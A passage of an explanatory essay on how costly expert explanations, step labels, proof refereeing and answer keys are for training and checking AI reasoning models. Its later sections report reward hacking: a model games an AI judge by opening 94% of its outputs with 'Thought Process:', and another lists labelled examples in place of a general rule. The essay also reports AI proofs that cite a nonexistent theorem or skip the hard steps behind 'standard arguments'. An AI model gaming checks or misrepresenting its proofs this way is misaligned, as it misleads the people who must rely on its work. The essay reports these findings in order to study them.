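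Another reason for caution is that Du and colleagues had only 50 human solutions, written by several people in different styles. They still hope a more consistent set would work. Both experiments also scored the trained models only on their answers. A model that had learned to miscount courses and still get 9 would have received full credit, so the scores don't show whether machine solutions teach sound reasoning.

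### How few examples are enough

Some training sets are now small enough for people to write. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, selected 1,000 difficult and varied questions and had a Gemini model write the reasoning traces. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model went from 8 correct answers to 15, and to 17 when the researchers made it reason for longer. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 49.0% to 56.6% without the longer reasoning. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the traces to be correct. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples did not substantially improve the results further.

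In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reached 57.1% on AIME by fine-tuning a model on 817 examples, while earlier models fine-tuned on a hundred times as many had reached 6.5%. They argue that a model already acquires the necessary knowledge in pretraining, and that a few good demonstrations are enough to show it how to use that knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains the s1 result the same way.

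If each explanation takes eight hours and specialists charge $150 an hour, 1,000 explanations would cost $1.2 million. A large laboratory could easily afford this, but it would have little reason to pay if models learn less from human solutions than from machine ones. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes training smaller models on selected machine traces as a practical approach with competitive results.

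However, a model of the same size as s1 trained on 800,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6% on AIME, while s1, trained on a thousand examples, scored 50% without the extra thinking. And if Ye and colleagues are right about why small sets work, the method should fail where the model lacks the necessary knowledge, because a few demonstrations can't supply a result that appeared nowhere in its earlier training data.

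Machine traces are also easiest to get for problems that some model can already solve. If no model can solve a question, there may be no machine solution worth imitating. Traces with wrong answers can still help if most of their steps are valid, but at the frontier of a subject, someone has to be able to judge those steps. For such questions, an expert's explanation may be the only good one available.

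### Where human explanations still matter

The fourth premise is true, but it is a weaker objection for training than it appears, because laboratories can get useful, if imperfect, reasoning traces from models for many tasks the models can nearly do. Faulty explanations do more harm when people rely on them to find mistakes than when they are used for training.

Zhai and colleagues used HLE's explanations to look for contradictions and missing assumptions in the questions and answers. With an explanation, an auditor can test an answer by looking for a step that fails instead of having to solve the problem. An explanation written by a model that was given the recorded answer is less useful for this, because it may show only how someone could defend that answer. The auditor needs to know why the question's writer believed the answer, including any mistake the writer made.

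Explanations for human students have to meet yet another standard. For their third version, the volunteers in Du and colleagues' experiment began each solution with simple special cases, a method from their own teaching that, in their experience, helps students understand a problem. The model learned less from this version than from any of the other three human versions.

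## Checking reasoning that someone else has written

The fifth premise is that checking reasoning is itself expensive. Many plans for cheaper labels assume instead that people can check reasoning with much less effort than it took to produce, in which case models could write the solutions and specialists would only have to read them.

For some problems, checking an answer is plainly easier than finding it. Someone who looks for the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find one. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the number. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows how to recover them from the product within a lifetime on an ordinary computer.

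A claim about every number is harder to check than a factorisation. Suppose a proof states, without an argument, that n² + n + 41 is always prime. A reader who tries n = 0, 1, 2 and so on will find forty primes in a row. The claim fails at n = 40, where the formula gives 1,681, or 41². A reader can reject a proof after finding one bad step, but to accept it they have to be satisfied that every step is correct.

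A missing step can be harder to check than a false one, because the reader has to either supply the argument or show that there isn't one. A long proof may have many such gaps. The mathematician Tom Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, referees at a leading journal could not certify the proof as a whole, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

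### Labelling one step at a time

Asking annotators to label each step of a solution can make checking more manageable. OpenAI did this on a large scale in 2023, as Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A model wrote solutions to competition problems from MATH, and people marked each step as positive (correct and sensible), negative (wrong or unreasonable) or neutral (doubtful, such as a step that was technically valid but misleading). They stopped at the first negative step, which saved labour.

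The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues favored solutions that their current scoring model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because labels on these would improve the model most.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" used step labels to train a process reward model, which estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. When the model chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, it picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. A model trained only on final answers did so 72.4% of the time, and choosing the most common answer was right 69.6% of the time. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so step labels may not explain the whole difference between them.

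PRM800K has about 11 labels per solution. If each label took a minute, the whole set would have taken 13,300 hours and, at GPQA's pay of about $100 an hour, cost $1.3 million. Many people with a mathematics degree can judge a school competition problem, so annotators are not scarce at this level.

The results depend on how an error is defined. *AutoPRM* (2024) gave annotators a standard solution for comparison and told them to find the first significant error, meaning a step with incorrect reasoning or one that someone would have to revise before the solution could succeed. This one judgment determined the labels for the whole solution, with every step before the error labelled "correct" and every later step "incorrect".

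This shortcut works badly for models that correct themselves. In the physics question about two orbiting masses, a model might measure from M₁, get −R(1 − 7α/12), notice that the origin is at the centre of mass, and finish with the right formula. The shortcut would mark the correction as wrong. *VisualPRM* (2025), which covers questions with images, therefore asked annotators to find every wrong step.

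*VisualPRM* divided its data into ten batches of about 300 solutions, reviewed roughly 10% of each batch and sent the batch back if the review found a mistake. This catches careless batches but can miss occasional errors. If 5% of the solutions in a batch had a wrong label, a random check of 30 would miss all of them about 21% of the time.

### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd*, by Peiyi Wang and colleagues (2023), scores each step of a solution automatically instead of using annotators. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of completions that reach the reference answer. This method doesn't require anyone to read the step, but it does require a known answer to the problem.

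The earlier problem about choosing four courses shows how this method can go wrong. The correct answer is 9, but a Gemma model reached it by counting the same 3 choices three times. The table applies the method to three partial solutions, with eight completions each. The completion counts are invented.

| Solution so far | Sound? | Completions that reach 9 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take English, then choose 3 of the other 5 courses: 10 ways | Yes | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
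| Count the choices with both mathematics courses, then count them again: 3 + 3 ways | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| Take English, then choose 3 of 6 other courses: 20 ways | No | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |

The method gives the double count almost the same value as the sound step, because a model that has made the mistake twice will probably make it a third time and arrive at 9. A simpler version labels a step good if any completion succeeds, and would label all three good.

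In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 solutions with correct answers (6.6%) scored 3 or less for reasoning quality. The scoring was automatic, and human annotators tested it with a rubric that gives up to 7 points for covering the steps of a reference solution. A valid argument that takes a different route could lose points under such a rubric, so some of the 66 may have been sound.

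On hard problems the opposite error, marking a correct step as wrong, matters more. If a step is correct but the model can finish the solution from there only 10% of the time, all eight completions will fail in 43% of cases, and the method will give the step a value of zero. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, that happens in 92% of cases. The labels are therefore least reliable on the problems that a laboratory most wants its model to learn. A wrong reference answer also makes every step label that depends on it unreliable, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to compare with.

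The labels were good enough to be useful for easier problems. A model with 7 billion parameters improved its score on the school word problems in GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1% after training with *Math-Shepherd*'s rewards.

### Agreeing on the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) used experts with doctoral-level mathematics to find the earliest error in solutions written by models. Three experts checked each solution, and the organisers could bring in two more if the first three disagreed. The organisers discarded a solution if five experts could not settle on one verdict. Harder problems usually needed more experts, especially when the final answer was wrong.

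The organisers discarded solutions on which the experts split two, two and one, so agreement apparently required three matching verdicts. If each expert had a 70% chance of finding the right step, at least three out of five would find it in 84% of solutions, compared with only half if the chance were 50%. This rule produces reliable labels, but it tends to remove the errors that are hardest to locate. A model that does well on the remaining solutions may still miss the kind of error that experts disagree on.

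*LSR-Ben* (2026) set a similar task in science and logic. For the science questions, its annotators had a bachelor's degree in the subject and had passed a competency test. At least two of three annotators had to agree on a label. They wrote down why they thought a step was wrong, and could read each other's reasons when their labels conflicted. This can help an annotator notice an error they missed, but it may also lead an annotator to give in to a confident colleague.

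People can also check labels made by models. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), people with bachelor's and graduate degrees reviewed step labels from two models. They accepted a label only if both the verdict and the model's stated reason for it were reasonable. GPT-4o's labels passed 66.8% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's passed 72.6%. Both models are from 2024, so current models would probably score higher.

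In later work, labels made without people still do not fully replace human labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tested several process reward models on *ProcessBench*. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model that finds no errors scores zero, even though it is right about every sound solution. A model trained on automatically generated labels scored very low. The paper's own method did 9.2% better than a model trained on step labels in the same experimental setup, but the best result came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had far more step-level supervision.

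### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

All of these solutions are to school, competition or undergraduate-level questions. The best evidence on the cost of checking at the frontier comes from First Proof, a project in which research mathematicians test AI systems on unpublished problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten problems that mathematicians had solved during their research. Each had a human proof of at most eight pages, which another specialist had checked.

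The contributors first tried the ten problems on several leading models, and no model solved any of them within the 30-minute limit. Selecting problems that models fail to solve can let false statements through, but the specialist's check of each human proof reduced that risk.

Four AI systems then had 24 hours to write proofs of up to 12 pages without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which received a single prompt per problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil came from a team mainly at ETH Zurich, Moonshot from the University of California, Los Angeles, and Momus from Princeton. A technical fault stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions to grade.

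Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June 2026. Two or three of them graded each solution without knowing which system had written it. Correctness counted most, but they also commented on novelty, writing and citations. They chose one of four recommendations:

- essentially flawless, if any objections concerned only style;
- minor revisions, if the errors were few and easy to correct;
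- major revisions, if a flaw in carrying out the strategy would take significant work to repair;
- reject, if the strategy could not clearly be saved.

Some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organisers told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field would repair the mistake. The revisions were minor if the referee was confident enough not to need to see the repair. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be rated below minor revisions, however badly written it was. The editors read the reports and gave each solution one verdict.

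| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Reject | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | $9,116 |

The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's solution passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system solved six or seven. ProofCouncil passed six, and Abouzaid and colleagues think it could plausibly have passed the one it failed to answer. Momus also had technical problems, which its developers say corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

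### Where the proofs failed

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the AI proofs tended to explain the routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. To justify a crucial claim, a proof might appeal to "standard arguments" without giving them, or cite a paper that didn't contain the claim.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the fourth problem is an extreme case. The problem, contributed by Larry Guth, asked for a proof about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Guth on a related subject, but the paper contains no such theorem. The cited theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and ChatGPT deduced the result from it in a few lines. Anyone who trusted the citation would have found the rest of the argument valid.

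Finding other errors took more than checking the references. The fifth problem concerned the long-run behaviour of a random process, and a crucial step in ChatGPT's proof required a property to hold everywhere. ChatGPT cited a result to justify this step, but the result gave the property only almost everywhere, which allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the mistake.

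The third problem shows that a probably correct answer can come with a bad proof. Suppose non-negative weights add up to 1, and each is included independently with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the included weights have at least a probability p of adding up to p or more. The problem's contributors suspect that this holds whenever p is at most 1/3, but their own proof covers only values up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

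Moonshot and ChatGPT both claimed to prove the whole range up to 1/3. Each proof relied on a lemma that was not in the sources it cited. Referees recommended rejecting both proofs. They found a counterexample to Moonshot's lemma, and a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's lemma would have settled an open conjecture. ProofCouncil proved the claim only for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It passed because its results were correct and partly new. Someone who compared only the final answers with the suspected truth would have preferred the two faulty proofs.

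### When referees disagreed

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tabulates the referees' individual recommendations. If we group the four levels of recommendation into pass and fail, the referees were unanimous on 38 of the 39 solutions. Two people who each passed 44% of solutions at random would agree on about half.

The table differs from First Proof's own account on three solutions. For two of them, it lists a "flawless" rating where the account has only minor revisions. For the third, it lists two referees instead of three. None of these differences changes whether a referee passed the solution.

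The referees split between pass and fail only on Moonshot's solution to the seventh problem, where one of the three asked for major revisions. All three thought it too badly written to publish but judged its mathematics correct, so the editors followed their rule and asked for minor revisions.

The referees disagreed more about how bad a failing proof was. ProofCouncil's solution to the eighth problem relied on a "fact" from the literature that nobody could find there. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof, so checking the solution turned into a research problem. They had some ideas but agreed that a full proof would need substantial work. Two recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

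The referees agreed with one another much more than the physicians in HealthBench did, but they met in the same place and could ask one another mathematical questions. These questions were only for clarification, and the referees were told to reach their own judgements. They could also have missed the same error, since no second panel graded the proofs. The result still suggests that specialists usually agree about a short proof when they have time to read it and clear rules for judging it.

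### Hours to solve and hours to check

Thirty people working for two days provide 60 expert-days, or about 1.5 for each of the 39 solutions, assuming everyone attended throughout. Some referees may have worked longer, because the grading period formally ended on 8 June. At eight hours a day and $150 an hour, the rate in the earlier invented example, the 60 days would cost about $1,850 per solution, or about $4,200 per acceptable proof, since only 17 solutions passed.

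A proof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12 to generate. Checking it was therefore about 160 times as expensive as producing it.

For people, though, solving most of the problems took much longer than checking the proofs. Before the test, the contributors had to describe how difficult each problem was, and several said how long they had spent.

| Problem | Reported time to solve |
|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours |
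| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks at a third of working time, or about 3 days |
| 1, computability theory | Several days |
| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student (an estimate) |
| 5, stochastic equations | 4 to 5 weeks for a group of three |
| 6, lattice theory | 4 to 5 months for two people |

If both mathematicians gave only a quarter of their time to the sixth problem, they spent 40 to 50 expert-days on it, about 30 times the average for checking one proof. Checking may have saved no time on the seventh problem. If all three co-authors took part, they spent 9 to 12 hours on it in total, while the average solution took about 12 hours to referee.

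These comparisons are rough. First Proof did not report refereeing time by problem, and the seventh problem may have taken less than average. A specialist checking a single AI proof of an unsolved problem would probably need longer than these referees did. Many of the referees' reports compare the AI proof with the human one, so they evidently knew a correct argument, and each referee could grade several attempts at the same problem.

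The fifth premise, that checking is expensive, is correct, but people still have reason to check a written solution rather than solve the problem themselves. Chung and colleagues warn that a checker may have to redo the solution, but this seems to apply mainly when a proof has a gap at a difficult point.

Even with this saving, labeling research-level proofs on the scale of PRM800K would be hard. At 1.5 expert-days each, checking 75,000 proofs would take more than 110,000 expert-days and cost almost $140 million. About 450 specialists would have to work full-time for a year, and each could check only proofs in their own narrow field.

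Length adds to the difficulty. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a 1,147-page AI proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework from particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. First Proof's referees covered at most about eight pages per expert-day. If the five physicists split the proof and worked at that rate, each would need about six weeks of full-time work. It could take much longer, because a mistake on page 50 may matter only on page 900, and the reader has to keep track of everything in between.

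### The February and October batches

First Proof's first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. The organisers published ten problems and let anyone try them for a week. They had planned to discuss the solutions on a message board, but some turned out to be "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. It was also hard to tell how much people had helped the models.

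OpenAI first said that at least five of its proofs were likely to be correct, then raised the number to six. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that mathematicians had already found possible holes in at least one of the six. In the organisers' own trials, models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review. Howlett (2026) reported on the batch in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* a day after the solutions appeared, when no proof had received a formal verdict.

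For the third batch, thirty reviewers again met for two days in October. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, so a reviewer could credit a correct argument while marking down poor citations. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and a solution that scored at least 0.5 counted as correct.

Negative scores discourage guessing. If a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no proof 0, submitting a proof that is correct with probability p has an expected score of 2p − 1, so a proof is worth submitting only if it is more likely right than wrong. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems and was correct on three of the other five. Each wrong proof that a system withholds also saves more than a day of referees' time.

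First Proof (2026) reported that two academic harnesses, ProofCouncil and MerLean, solved nine and four of the ten problems respectively, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Together, the systems solved all ten. The writing had improved less than the problem-solving. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

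Running Astra on all ten problems cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. The reviewers had at most 45 solutions to grade, which gave them about 1.3 expert-days for each. The cost of a proof from OpenAI's model had fallen by more than two-thirds in four months, while the time available to check one had hardly changed. At $150 an hour, checking a proof now cost more than 400 times as much as generating one with Astra.

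### Olympiad proofs

Proofs for mathematical olympiads are easier to grade. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each, with official solutions and a marking scheme for partial progress. In 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 of the 42 points. Three former medallists graded each of its proofs independently and then had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind had the competition's own graders mark its model's proofs.

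Contestants have four and a half hours for three problems, and the solutions need only school mathematics. Graders rarely have to check whether an unfamiliar claim appears in the literature, a task that took up much of the referees' attention at First Proof. Many former contestants are qualified to grade any of the problems. Labels on proofs are therefore fairly cheap at this level, but they don't show whether a model can write or grade a proof that depends on recent research.

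### Models as graders

If models could grade proofs as well as specialists do, most of this cost would disappear. *QEDBench* (2026) tests model graders on university-level mathematics. Experts with PhD-level training gave each proof one of six marks between 0 and 1. The model graders used two kinds of rubric, one based on the standard of a particular undergraduate course and the other on whether the proof was fundamentally correct by an expert's standards. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the rubrics and Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, so a mistake in a rubric could lead every model grader that used it to mark proofs wrongly. The experts' marks are needed to detect such errors. A model grader that matched the experts would still need to be tested on research problems, which may have no standard solution.

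*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* offers some evidence from research mathematics. In its system, Ansatz, several copies of a model propose intermediate results, and a separate verifier decides which ones to keep. In one experiment, the copies that proposed results also reviewed them, and they rejected only 3 of 831. A fresh verifier later reviewed 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20, or 10%. As a result, the researchers withdrew one of the seven problems that the system had apparently solved.

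The verifier rejected 6% of the main results it reviewed and 12% of the supporting ones. The 206 results were not a random sample, so the overall error rate could differ. The verifier also used the same underlying model as the copies whose work it judged, and could have missed errors that a specialist would see. The experiment shows that a model should not grade its own work, but not that a fresh copy checks reasoning as well as an expert does.

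The same paper credits Ansatz with passes on all ten of First Proof's second-batch problems, one of them for a partial result. Ansatz's verifier had accepted the arguments, and separate sessions then compared their conclusions with the published answers and the referees' summaries. No panel of specialists refereed the proofs, so these passes are not equivalent to First Proof's. Comparing conclusions shows little when the problem already states what to prove, as four of the ten did. ChatGPT's solution to the fourth problem used a theorem that did not exist to reach the required conclusion.

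People also graded the Ramanujan Challenge, in which contestants used AI tools to prove mathematical statements. Its organisers built an AI-assisted evaluation pipeline, and contestants could include a formal proof that a program can check. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that the first correct solutions to three questions were written proofs with no formal version, so a person had to read them.

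Models may be more useful for finding flaws than for approving proofs. Momus's solution to the fourth problem began with two false inequalities. If every length in the problem doubles, the left side of each grows by a factor of 16 and the right side by 32, so no inequality of that kind can hold at every size. A specialist can confirm this objection in a minute, whether a person or a model raises it. If a model had found such a flaw in 13 of the 19 rejected second-batch solutions, the referees would have had a third fewer proofs to read, but they would still have had to read the other 26 in full.

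## Answers that a program can check

The sixth premise is that no other source of labels removes the need for experts. A computer program, the obvious alternative, can mark millions of answers at almost no cost by comparing short answers with an answer key, running code against tests or checking formal proofs. But someone has to supply the key, write the tests or state the theorem.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from answers

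The first widely known reasoning model to learn this way was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. As DeepSeek-AI explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with a general language model and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates written solutions. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in mathematics, coding or logic.
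2. A program found the final answer in each attempt, which had to be in a fixed place such as a box, and compared it with the reference answer. For coding questions, it ran tests.
3. An attempt earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
4. The training algorithm made attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

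The algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same question. If r is an attempt's reward, the strength of the push is

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose that all 16 attempts use the right format and 4 have the right answer. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the training update weights each correct attempt by +1.73 and each wrong one by −0.58.

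After 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had not given it any worked solutions to imitate at this stage, although its earlier training text surely contained many. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the final model, DeepSeek-R1, with several thousand examples of readable reasoning.

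Verifiable rewards therefore make explanations largely unnecessary for training, but reference answers are still needed. R1-Zero was trained on its question set 1.6 times over, so the set must have held about 208,000 questions (10,400 steps × 32 questions / 1.6), each with an answer or tests. The set would have cost $42 million at GPQA's $200 a question, or $1.5 billion at the $7,200 of the invented research-level question. DeepSeek probably paid for few of the answers, because problems from old competitions already have them, but nobody has a similar stock of research-level questions.

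The method also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of cases. Every attempt then has the same reward, and the model learns nothing from the question.

A wrong reference answer can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose the answer key for the question about two orbiting masses wrongly gives −R(1 − 7α/12), and 15 of 16 attempts give the correct formula. The one attempt that measures from the wrong point matches the key and gets an advantage of +3.87, while each correct attempt gets −0.26. GRPO reinforces a rewarded answer most strongly when it is rare, which helps a model learn from a breakthrough but also reinforces a rare mistake that the key marks as correct.

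### Errors in the program that compares answers

Training on verifiable rewards is now a standard way to improve reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in the programs that give the rewards. They report that most open reasoning models depend on this training, and that developers are extending it from mathematics and code to medicine, science and open-ended writing.

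A program that compares answers by fixed rules seldom accepts a wrong answer in mathematics, but it rejects 7% to 14% of correct ones on average. On general science questions, it rejects 42% to 65% of correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and most of the time these had been rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. For example, −R − 5αR/12 equals −R(1 + 5α/12), but a program that compares them character by character will treat them as different answers.

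Better software can fix many of these errors in mathematics. It helps less with answers in words, such as the speed of RNA polymerase in the FrontierScience biology question, which a student could phrase in dozens of ways. Developers often use a second language model to judge such answers, but a model in training can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to approve responses that opened this way. DeepSeek had avoided trained judges for its reasoning questions because of this risk.

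People still have to decide what form an answer should take. They also have to keep reviewing what the program accepts, because a model's answers change as it learns. How well the method works on frontier-level questions is uncertain. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Training on wrong and random rewards

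*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that a model learned nearly as well from wrong answers as from correct ones. If models could learn just as well from wrong answers, nobody would have to pay for correct ones. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4% before training.

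| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss for each attempt) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the second row, Shao and colleagues had the untrained model answer each question many times and kept only the questions on which its most common answer was wrong. They then rewarded attempts that gave that wrong answer.

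Llama and OLMo models generally stayed about the same or got worse with wrong or random rewards. Even Qwen gained little from these rewards on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the model. Its scores changed by −0.4 to 4.5 points, clearly less than the gain from correct answers.

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word. If the limit is 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This could favour the model's existing habits. One of Qwen's habits was to write Python code in its reasoning without running it. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with such code and 28.0% without. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to about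 90% or more after training, even when the rewards were wrong or random.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping is too weak to explain the gains, and they found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it makes fewer wrong attempts that could earn a reward by chance. This seems to be a better explanation of why an accurate model is harmed less than of why it improves.

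Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, Qwen completed none of the problems. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards produced steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the effect to memorised answers and examines Qwen's layers for the mechanism.

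Part of the gain may not come from learning. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's starting score was low partly because the test wrapped each question in a chat format that the base model had never learned to use. Without that format, the base model scored about as well as the trained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least score higher than the base model does when given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no further training.

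Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave random rewards to versions of OLMo saved at different points in its original training, then tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems. A version from the later stage, when developers add more carefully chosen data, rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in its best run. A slightly earlier version never got above 14%, despite training on the same attempts with the same rewards. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out an ability a model has but does not yet use reliably.

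That 80% was the best of 16 runs, and the average gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Finding the best run requires testing all 16 on questions with known answers, so a laboratory that relied on random rewards would still need a reliable answer key, although a much smaller one.

### How much a wrong key costs

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers in the experiment by Shao and colleagues and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, a program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers.

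When only truly wrong answers were left, the trained model scored 9% lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct answers, and about the same as one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. It beat the untrained model when each had one attempt at a problem, but the untrained model solved more when each had several. Training on wrong answers had apparently made the model better at presenting its usual answer and worse at finding others. Training with random numbers as reference answers lowered the model's score below where it started.

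Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of mistakes that people had made. BIRD is a set of questions about databases, each with a query that should retrieve the answer. Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 600 by hand and corrected 372 (62%). One author proposed each correction and another verified it. Five models trained on the original sample were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected sample.

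Other experiments seem to show that models can tolerate a great many errors. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without any reversals. Random errors of this kind weaken the signal but don't change its direction. If a program wrongly rewards a share f of incorrect attempts and wrongly rejects a share m of correct ones, the useful signal shrinks by a factor of

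1 − f − m.

With 40% of rewards reversed, the factor is 0.2, so the model learns slowly but still in the right direction. At 50%, the factor is zero, so the model can't learn from the rewards.

Unlike random noise, a specialist's mistake in the answer key makes the checker reject the correct answer every time the question comes up, and reward the model whenever it makes the same mistake. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the damage from such errors grew from 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong to 9.8% when all of them were. A laboratory can probably tolerate a few percent of wrong answers, but that share rises as it drops the questions its model has learned to solve.

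### Lucky guesses and questions that need an argument

A program that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound solution. This matters most on hard questions, where sound solutions are rare. Suppose a model properly solves a four-option question in 1% of attempts and guesses in the rest. It will earn a reward in 1% + 0.25 × 99%, or about 26%, of its attempts, and only 1 in 26 of those will contain sound reasoning. If the answer is instead a large number or a long formula, a guess might succeed only once in a thousand tries, and 10 in 11 rewarded attempts would then contain sound reasoning.

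Question writers can therefore make the reward more reliable by asking for answers that are hard to guess, as FrontierMath does. This takes skill and restricts what they can ask. For example, the most interesting question in a research paper is often whether a conjecture is true, but a model that guesses at random will answer it correctly half the time.

Models can also find shortcuts that the writer did not foresee. In one benchmark, models were supposed to work out a general rule from examples, but the program checked only whether the rule sorted those examples correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that on up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained this way listed the examples with their labels instead of giving a general rule.

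The answer to many research questions is an argument. First Proof's problems mostly ask for proofs, and a historian's explanation of why a treaty failed has no final answer to compare with a key. The usual workaround is to ask for something a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems in mathematics can't take this form because they ask for a proof of a general statement. When a problem can take this form, specialists still have to write a separate program to check its solutions. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, an earlier benchmark of this kind, dropped two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Its organisers estimate that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind.

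### Tests for computer code

For code, a set of tests takes the place of the answer key. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. The programmer who writes the tests has to think of the ways a program could go wrong, but doesn't have to foresee every correct program.

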